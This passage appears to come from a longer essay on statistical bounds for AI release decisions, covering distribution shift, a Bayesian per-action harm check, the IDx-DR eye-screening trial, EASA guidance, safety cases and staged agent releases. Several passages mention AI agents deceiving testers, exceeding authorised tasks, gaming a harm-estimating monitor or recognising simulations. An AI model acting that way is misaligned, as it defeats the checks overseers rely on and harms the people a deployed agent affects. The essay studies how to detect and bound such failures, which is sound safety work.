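The most direct remedy is to draw test cases from real use. A developer can give a new model a random sample of last week's queries, which removes the difference between benchmark prompts and ordinary requests. These queries also contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. Next week's queries can still differ from last week's, but monitoring after release can help detect the change.

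Replaying old traffic works well for single questions but less well for conversations, because what a user writes next depends on the model's last answer. It is harder still for agents, because replaying a request to edit a company's files requires a copy of those files and simulated versions of every service the agent contacts. Old traffic also lacks the attacks that people will invent once they can study the new model.

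### Reweighting and worst-case bounds

If only the mix of known uses changes, the evaluator can correct the bound by reweighting the existing results, without new tests. Suppose the evaluator has shown that a model fails in at most one in 100,000 ordinary conversations and one in 1,000 agent tasks. If agent tasks make up 1 per cent of use, the overall bound is about two in 100,000. If they grow to 20 per cent, it rises to about 21 in 100,000. This works only if the evaluator knows the share of each kind of use accurately and the failure rate within each kind stays stable.

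An evaluator who doesn't know what mix of cases the policy will meet in use can compute the highest failure rate over a set of possible distributions. How far this raises the bound depends on how the evaluator defines the set. For a test bound of one in a million, allowing any distribution within a total variation distance of 1 per cent raises the bound to about 1 per cent. Majumdar and colleagues measured the permitted change in robots' environments by KL divergence, and a divergence of 0.01 raises the same test bound to about one in 640. Allowing each case to become at most ten times as common raises the test bound only to one in 100,000.

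A limit on the density ratio is therefore the most practical choice for rare failures. Someone who accepts a tenfold limit can show that the failure rate in use is at most one in a million by running 30 million trials without a failure, instead of three million. But the limit has to come from knowledge of the users and the system. It is plausible for gradual changes in ordinary demand, but not for an attack that thousands of people copy overnight.

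### A bound that does not need independent data

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead propose checking each action just before an agent carries it out. The check uses many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. Each theory has a prior weight, which Bayes' rule updates as data arrive. The check ranks the theories by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks the action if any theory it keeps gives too high a probability of harm.

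Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ its prior weight. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

$$\Pr(\text{harm under }\tau^*)\le\max_{\tau\text{ kept}}\Pr(\text{harm under }\tau).$$

The proof uses the same kind of argument as confidence sequences. The reciprocal of the true theory's weight does not grow on average, so the chance that this weight ever falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$ is at most $\delta$. While the weight stays above that level, it exceeds $\alpha$, and because the weights of all theories sum to 1, the check keeps the true theory.

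The bound doesn't require the data to be independent or come from an unchanging distribution, so it can cover users who adapt and agents who influence one another. The agent also doesn't have to behave in tests as it does in use, because the check evaluates each real action. But the bound depends on the prior giving some weight to the true theory, including how users and other agents respond.

The check can make an agent excessively cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and too high a reward caused an explosion. With 1,024 candidate theories given equal prior weights, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00005 for 95 per cent confidence, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the check blocked almost every action, so the agent had few explosions but earned little. Explosions were frequent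 when $\alpha$ was close to 1, because the check blocked few actions.

Realistic theories would make this worse. If the prior weight halves with each bit of a theory's description, a true theory of 1,000 bits has a weight of about $10^{-301}$. The check must then keep almost every rival that the data have not overwhelmingly refuted. In an unfamiliar situation, two theories may fit all past data equally well and differ only on whether the next action is harmful. The check will use the more pessimistic one, which is safe but may prevent the agent from doing anything new.

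Bengio and colleagues list further open problems, such as how to define harm, how to compute the weights for large theories and how to allow for errors in that computation. If a neural network estimates the probability of harm, an agent might learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates. The theorem bounds the harm predicted by exact calculation, so it does not cover the network's errors.

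## Which release decisions a bound can support

A bound gives an upper limit on how often a system fails. Whether to release the system also depends on how much harm failures or a delay would cause, and on how likely the system seemed to be unsafe before testing. Kaur combines these in a decision rule.

### From test result to decision

Suppose a system is either unsafe or acceptable, and testing leaves a probability $P$ that it is unsafe. Releasing an unsafe system costs $C_R$, and holding back an acceptable one costs $C_D$. The expected cost of releasing is $P\,C_R$ and the expected cost of waiting is $(1-P)\,C_D$, so release is the better choice when

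$$\frac{P}{1-P}\times\frac{C_R}{C_D}\le 1.$$

The first factor is the odds that the system is unsafe, and the second is the cost ratio, $L$. So if the prior odds are $O_0$, the likelihood ratio of a clean test must be at most $1/(L\,O_0)$, which is the threshold $\tau$ in Kaur's sample-size formula.

A regulator who considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds that the policy is unsafe, has a threshold of 0.01. If "acceptable" means half the harm rate that counts as "unsafe", the regulator needs 915 trials without harm when the unsafe rate is 1 per cent, 9,204 when it is 0.1 per cent, and 92,097 when it is 0.01 per cent.

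The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the cost ratio. Raising the ratio from 100 to 10,000 doubles the number of trials, while making the harm ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. Prior odds can matter more than either. If the regulator's prior odds that the system is unsafe are one in 1,000, multiplying them by a cost ratio of 100 gives 0.1, and the rule permits release without testing. The prior odds therefore need as strong a justification as the test results.

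Meeting a threshold with an ordinary 95 per cent bound is a weaker standard than this regulator's. Bringing the bound down to 1 per cent takes 299 trials without harm, but those trials reduce the odds that the harm rate is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent by a factor of only 4.5. If the prior odds are even and wrongly releasing the policy is 100 times as bad as wrongly waiting, releasing would still have 22 times the expected loss of waiting.

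If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the acceptable system in this example does half as much harm as the unsafe one. A cost ratio of 100 is then possible only if the acceptable system's harms cancel about 99 per cent of its benefits, so delaying it forgoes almost no net benefit. A regulator whose cost ratio is high because failures are terrible should instead compare the unsafe system with a nearly harmless one. That comparison needs half as many trials, about 459 at a harm rate of 1 per cent.

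### An eye test that passed

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first AI diagnostic system the FDA had allowed to give a result without a clinician interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision.

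The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary-care practices. An outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end. Ordinary staff with four hours' training took the photographs. Specialist photographers then took better images of the same eyes, and expert readers graded those images without seeing the system's output. The trial therefore produced a held-out bound under conditions close to those of intended use.

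To succeed, the trial had to show with 97.5 per cent confidence that the system's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it catches) was above 75 per cent and its specificity (the share of other patients it clears) was above 77.5 per cent. The trial also had higher performance goals, and Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), a copy of the FDA's decision summary, lists those higher goals as the thresholds.

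| | Level to exclude | Goal | Observed | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 81.1% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 86.5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded all its endpoints, including 85 per cent sensitivity. The measured sensitivity was above 85 per cent, but its lower bound was 81.1 per cent, so the trial established only that the system misses at most 18.9 per cent of patients with the disease. Raising the bound to 85 per cent at the same measured sensitivity would have required about four times as many of these patients.

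The conclusion held under a pessimistic assumption about missing data. Counting all forty patients without an expert grading as errors by the system lowered its sensitivity to 80.7 per cent. The lower end of the confidence interval was then 76.7 per cent, still just above 75.

The system missed nearly one case in five, but the alternative was worse. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly caught between 33 and 73 per cent of cases by the same standard, and fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of examinations. The worst errors were also rare, since the system caught 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was in danger. Doctors should encourage patients with a negative result to test again later. Under the decision rule, then, delay was harmful and most wrong results were recoverable.

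The thresholds still depended on judgement. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022) lists goals of 82 per cent sensitivity and 87 per cent specificity for AEYE-DS, a competing system for the same disease. Its developer could therefore miss more cases but had to raise fewer false alarms.

The trial's high rate of usable results did not hold in another setting. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 875 patients in a German diabetes hospital (*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*). Only 63.4 per cent got a result, compared with 96.1 per cent of trial patients with an expert grading. The hospital did not use eye drops to widen the pupils, which nearly a quarter of the trial patients had needed, and its staff could not retake photographs that the software had rejected. Among patients who got a result, the system understated the disease in only 4.8 per cent. The main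 failure was therefore abstention, and a clinic that planned around the trial's figure would have had far too few eye specialists available.

### Bounds in aviation guidance

In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, explicitly asks applicants for generalisation bounds. It defines these as limits, at a stated confidence level, on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in use. Applicants propose a bound and must then verify it on a separate test set. EASA gives a bound based on the VC dimension as an example, but concludes that for large models such as neural networks, the values are often too large "without an unreasonable amount of training data". It leaves open the possibility of sharper bounds in future and meanwhile points applicants to bounds computed from test data, though these need a large test set.

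EASA's guidance currently covers models trained without labelled answers only in components whose failure would have minor consequences. One reason is that a bound is expected to be particularly hard to show for these models.

EASA also requires a developer to propose and verify the bound again when giving a model a new application or installing it where operating conditions differ. Moving the same model to new computer hardware does not require this, though the developer still has to test the model on that hardware. An engineer who retrains the model after seeing the test results may need a new test set.

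None of this is enough on its own to authorise an aircraft. The measured performance goes into a safety assessment of the larger system, where other components can catch the model's errors. The guidance is also still developing. EASA (2026) describes a third version of the concept paper, published for comment in June, and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they verify generalisation. The new version extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where independent test cases are harder to define than for photographs.

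### How developers decide on frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have no threshold equivalent to the 75 per cent that IDx-DR had to beat. Their published reasons for releasing or withholding a model concern what it can do and how it behaved in tests.

Anthropic concluded in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that conclusion in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect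 a higher risk.

In the decision rule, limited capability lowers the prior odds. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan doesn't pose that danger, whatever it would do with more ability, so a bound on how often it would try is unnecessary. This argument doesn't apply to a more capable model, and clean tests of the old model can't substitute for the argument.

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Failure counts presumably informed that judgement, but the reported reasons were kinds of misbehaviour rather than a bound above a stated limit.

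Test counts are much better at supporting a decision to refuse release than a decision to approve it. Suppose a company allows an agent to exceed its instructions in at most 1 per cent of tasks, and it does so in 5 of 100 independent tests. The company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least 2.0 per cent, which is enough to reject the agent. If all 100 tests had been clean, the upper bound would still have been 3 per cent, too high to show that the agent met the limit.

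Outsiders can't judge whether a bound is sufficient unless the developer states how much risk it is willing to accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that developers did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Sixteen companies promised that year to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by a model's capabilities. At the end of 2025, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public attempts to estimate risk still largely stopped at measuring capabilities, which is only one input to a risk estimate.

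### Thresholds, safety cases and proofs

Koessler and colleagues want developers to state numerical limits, such as a maximum increase in the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage. British nuclear regulators similarly treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable, leaving a wide range in between for judgement. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing the risk estimate.

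One objection to a hard limit on risk is that nobody can estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably, and the limit would reward whoever produces the lowest estimate. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and say they should inform decisions but not determine them. Their best answer is that a capability threshold also depends on a risk estimate. Anyone who says a model is safe enough below some capability level has guessed how much harm it could do, and writing the guess down lets others dispute it. That is a good reason to publish a risk threshold, but the estimates still aren't accurate enough to pass or fail a model automatically.

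A safety case can use evidence other than failure counts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts of a safety case: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, the supporting evidence and the conditions under which the argument holds. Its example objective is an annual probability below one in 10 million that the system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. Showing this from operating experience alone would take 30 million years without such an event. The example safety case instead relies on an argument that the model lacks the necessary capabilities, supported by tests, expert judgement and forecasts of how much users could improve the model after release.

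Doubt about a safety argument restricts how low a risk anyone can claim. Suppose an argument, if sound, puts the risk below a limit of one in 10 million per year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in 1,000 per year. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the limit. Getting below the limit would require more than 99.99 per cent confidence in the argument.

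Critics have long warned that safety cases can give false assurance. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) favour safety cases, but acknowledge in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking. They recall the review that followed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which showed how a safety case can become a paper exercise. The best defence comes from Buhl and colleagues, who point out that writing out the argument helps reviewers find its gaps. A developer who releases a model without a safety case still relies on some argument that nobody can check.

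Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. In established industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. The versions for frontier AI mostly justify releasing a finished model on the ground that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and for which test flights are only part of the evidence. They also criticise a published example that cites test evidence for a claim of no risk of novel cyberattacks but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

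AI developers could fairly answer that they lack the design knowledge an aircraft maker has. As Touzet and colleagues explain, training fits billions of numbers to data, and engineers have no blueprint that explains why the result behaves as it does. This is why developers rely so heavily on release tests, but it doesn't make those tests stronger evidence. Developers do control what goes into the training data, which tools an agent receives and who can switch it off. Records of those decisions would strengthen a safety case where a failure count is weakest.

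Others want proof in place of testing. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. Such a proof can cover every situation in the model, including those too rare to sample. Bengio and colleagues' check on each action belongs to the same line of work. Touzet and colleagues argue from history, having found that all five sectors they examined, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combined deterministic guarantees for unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates for other risks.

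The strongest reply is that a proof covers only the modelled world. If the model omits the way a disaster would happen, the disaster can happen even though the proof is valid. Checking the model against reality requires sampling again, with all its limits. Proponents can answer that a proof can be useful without covering the whole world, since engineers can verify a small program that blocks certain commands far more thoroughly than they can test the large learned model that issues them. This seems the most promising use of proof for the rarest and worst harms, because it replaces millions of trials with a claim about a component that people can understand.

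### Replacing one version of a narrow tool

In 2022 the FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR by comparing it with version 2.0. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), the evidence was a retrospective study using data from the original trial. The new version's sensitivity in that study was 87.69 per cent, with an interval of 82.24 to 91.95. The old version's sensitivity was 87.4 per cent, so that interval alone does not rule out a drop of about five percentage points.

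Running both versions on the same patients gives a much more precise answer. As with a network and its surrogate, the new version's miss rate is at most the old version's miss rate plus the share of diseased patients whom the old version catches but the new one misses.

Suppose a developer runs both versions on 1,000 new patients with the disease. The new version misses 4 whom the old one caught, and catches 15 whom the old one missed. The exact 95 per cent upper bound on the share of patients missed only by the new version is 0.9 per cent. If doctors would accept one more missed patient in 100 in exchange for the new version's other advantages, the bound supports the replacement. The developer should make the same comparison for false alarms.

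With 8 patients lost and 8 gained, the bound would be 1.4 per cent. The developer should then keep the old version and collect more data, which does little harm because the old version still works. With 20 lost and 5 gained, the developer has positive grounds to refuse the new version, since two equally good versions would produce a split this unfavourable to the new one only about once in 500 tests.

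This is the easiest kind of release decision to support with statistics, because the old version provides both the standard and a fallback. The main cost is finding patients with the disease. At the disease rate in the IDx-DR trial, finding 1,000 of them requires examining more than 4,000 people. Reusing the original trial's images costs less, but the bound is truly held-out only if those images were not used in any way to develop the new version.

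### Widening a staged release

Suppose a travel company has an agent that changes hotel bookings. Each mistake costs about £20 to fix, and the company will tolerate one mistake per 1,000 tasks. The company first releases the agent to a random 1 per cent of customers, so that they resemble the rest, and staff check every change.

After 10,000 tasks they have found 4 mistakes. The exact 95 per cent bound is 0.092 per cent, just below the 0.1 per cent limit, but it is valid only if the company had planned to check once, after 10,000 tasks. A company that checks every day needs a confidence sequence like the one for driverless cars. With the same bet on a rate one tenth of the limit, and still only 4 mistakes, the bound falls to 0.1 per cent after 13,562 tasks. The company should therefore wait for about 3,600 more tasks without a mistake before widening the release.

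The company could afford a wrong decision here. At a million tasks a day, mistakes at the permitted rate would cost £20,000 a day. If each task saves the company 50 pence, the agent saves £500,000 a day and would still pay for itself at ten times that rate. The company can base this decision mostly on the bound because the losses are known and staff can reverse them.

The company also needs a rule for stopping early. If it bets on twice the permitted rate, as in the test for detecting an unsafe car, as few as eight mistakes in the first 2,500 tasks would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is above the limit. The company should then withdraw the agent without waiting to complete the planned sample.

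A single fault can also cause many failures at once. For example, a change at a booking site could make the agent cancel every reservation it touches, even after thousands of good results the previous week. Releasing the agent to more customers in steps limits how many of them such a fault can affect before staff notice. This depends on failures showing up quickly, as cancelled bookings do, but a leaked password may go unnoticed for longer.

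### An agent that could cause irreversible harm

Suppose a developer wants to let an agent adjust valves and temperatures in chemical plants, where a bad enough setting could kill 1,000 people. The agent would carry out a million tasks a year across all the plants. Under the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example, one such disaster in 10 million years, the permitted rate would be one in 10 trillion tasks. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the agent meets this limit would take about 30 trillion independent trials without a disaster, or 82,000 years at a million simulated tasks a day.

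Three million clean trials would leave a bound of one in a million per task. At a million tasks a year, that allows one disaster a year, 10 million times the limit. The bound is nonvacuous but far too weak to justify a release. The record doesn't show that the agent is dangerous, since a perfectly safe agent would have produced the same one, but the developer has to justify releasing it.

The decision rule gives the same answer. If an unsafe agent causes a disaster once in a billion tasks, which is a one in 1,000 chance each year, and a safe agent never does, then three million clean trials reduce the odds that the agent is unsafe by 0.3 per cent. If a wrong release would be a million times as bad as a delay, those odds must be below one in a million to justify release, and almost all of that confidence must come from something other than the tests. Even the 0.3 per cent reduction would be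 doubtful if the agent could recognise simulations.

Failures would be far more informative. If one of 1,000 realistic simulations produced a disastrous setting, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was at least one in 19,500 tasks. That would mean at least about 51 disasters a year, so a single failure should be enough for the developer to refuse release. Fixing that failure and running another 1,000 clean simulations would not reverse the decision, because the new upper bound on the rate would still be 0.3 per cent.

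The developer can make progress by restricting what the agent can do. Engineers could add a separate interlock that rejects any combination of settings outside a safe range, and prove that it does so for every possible command. A safety case based on chemistry and plant records would still have to establish whether the range is safe and whether the agent could cause a disaster without leaving it. If those questions remain open, the developer could let the agent only propose settings and have operators decide on each one. A few thousand trials could then bound how often the agent makes a bad proposal, but the operators would need a separate test, on proposals that include dangerous ones, to measure how many of the dangerous ones they approve.
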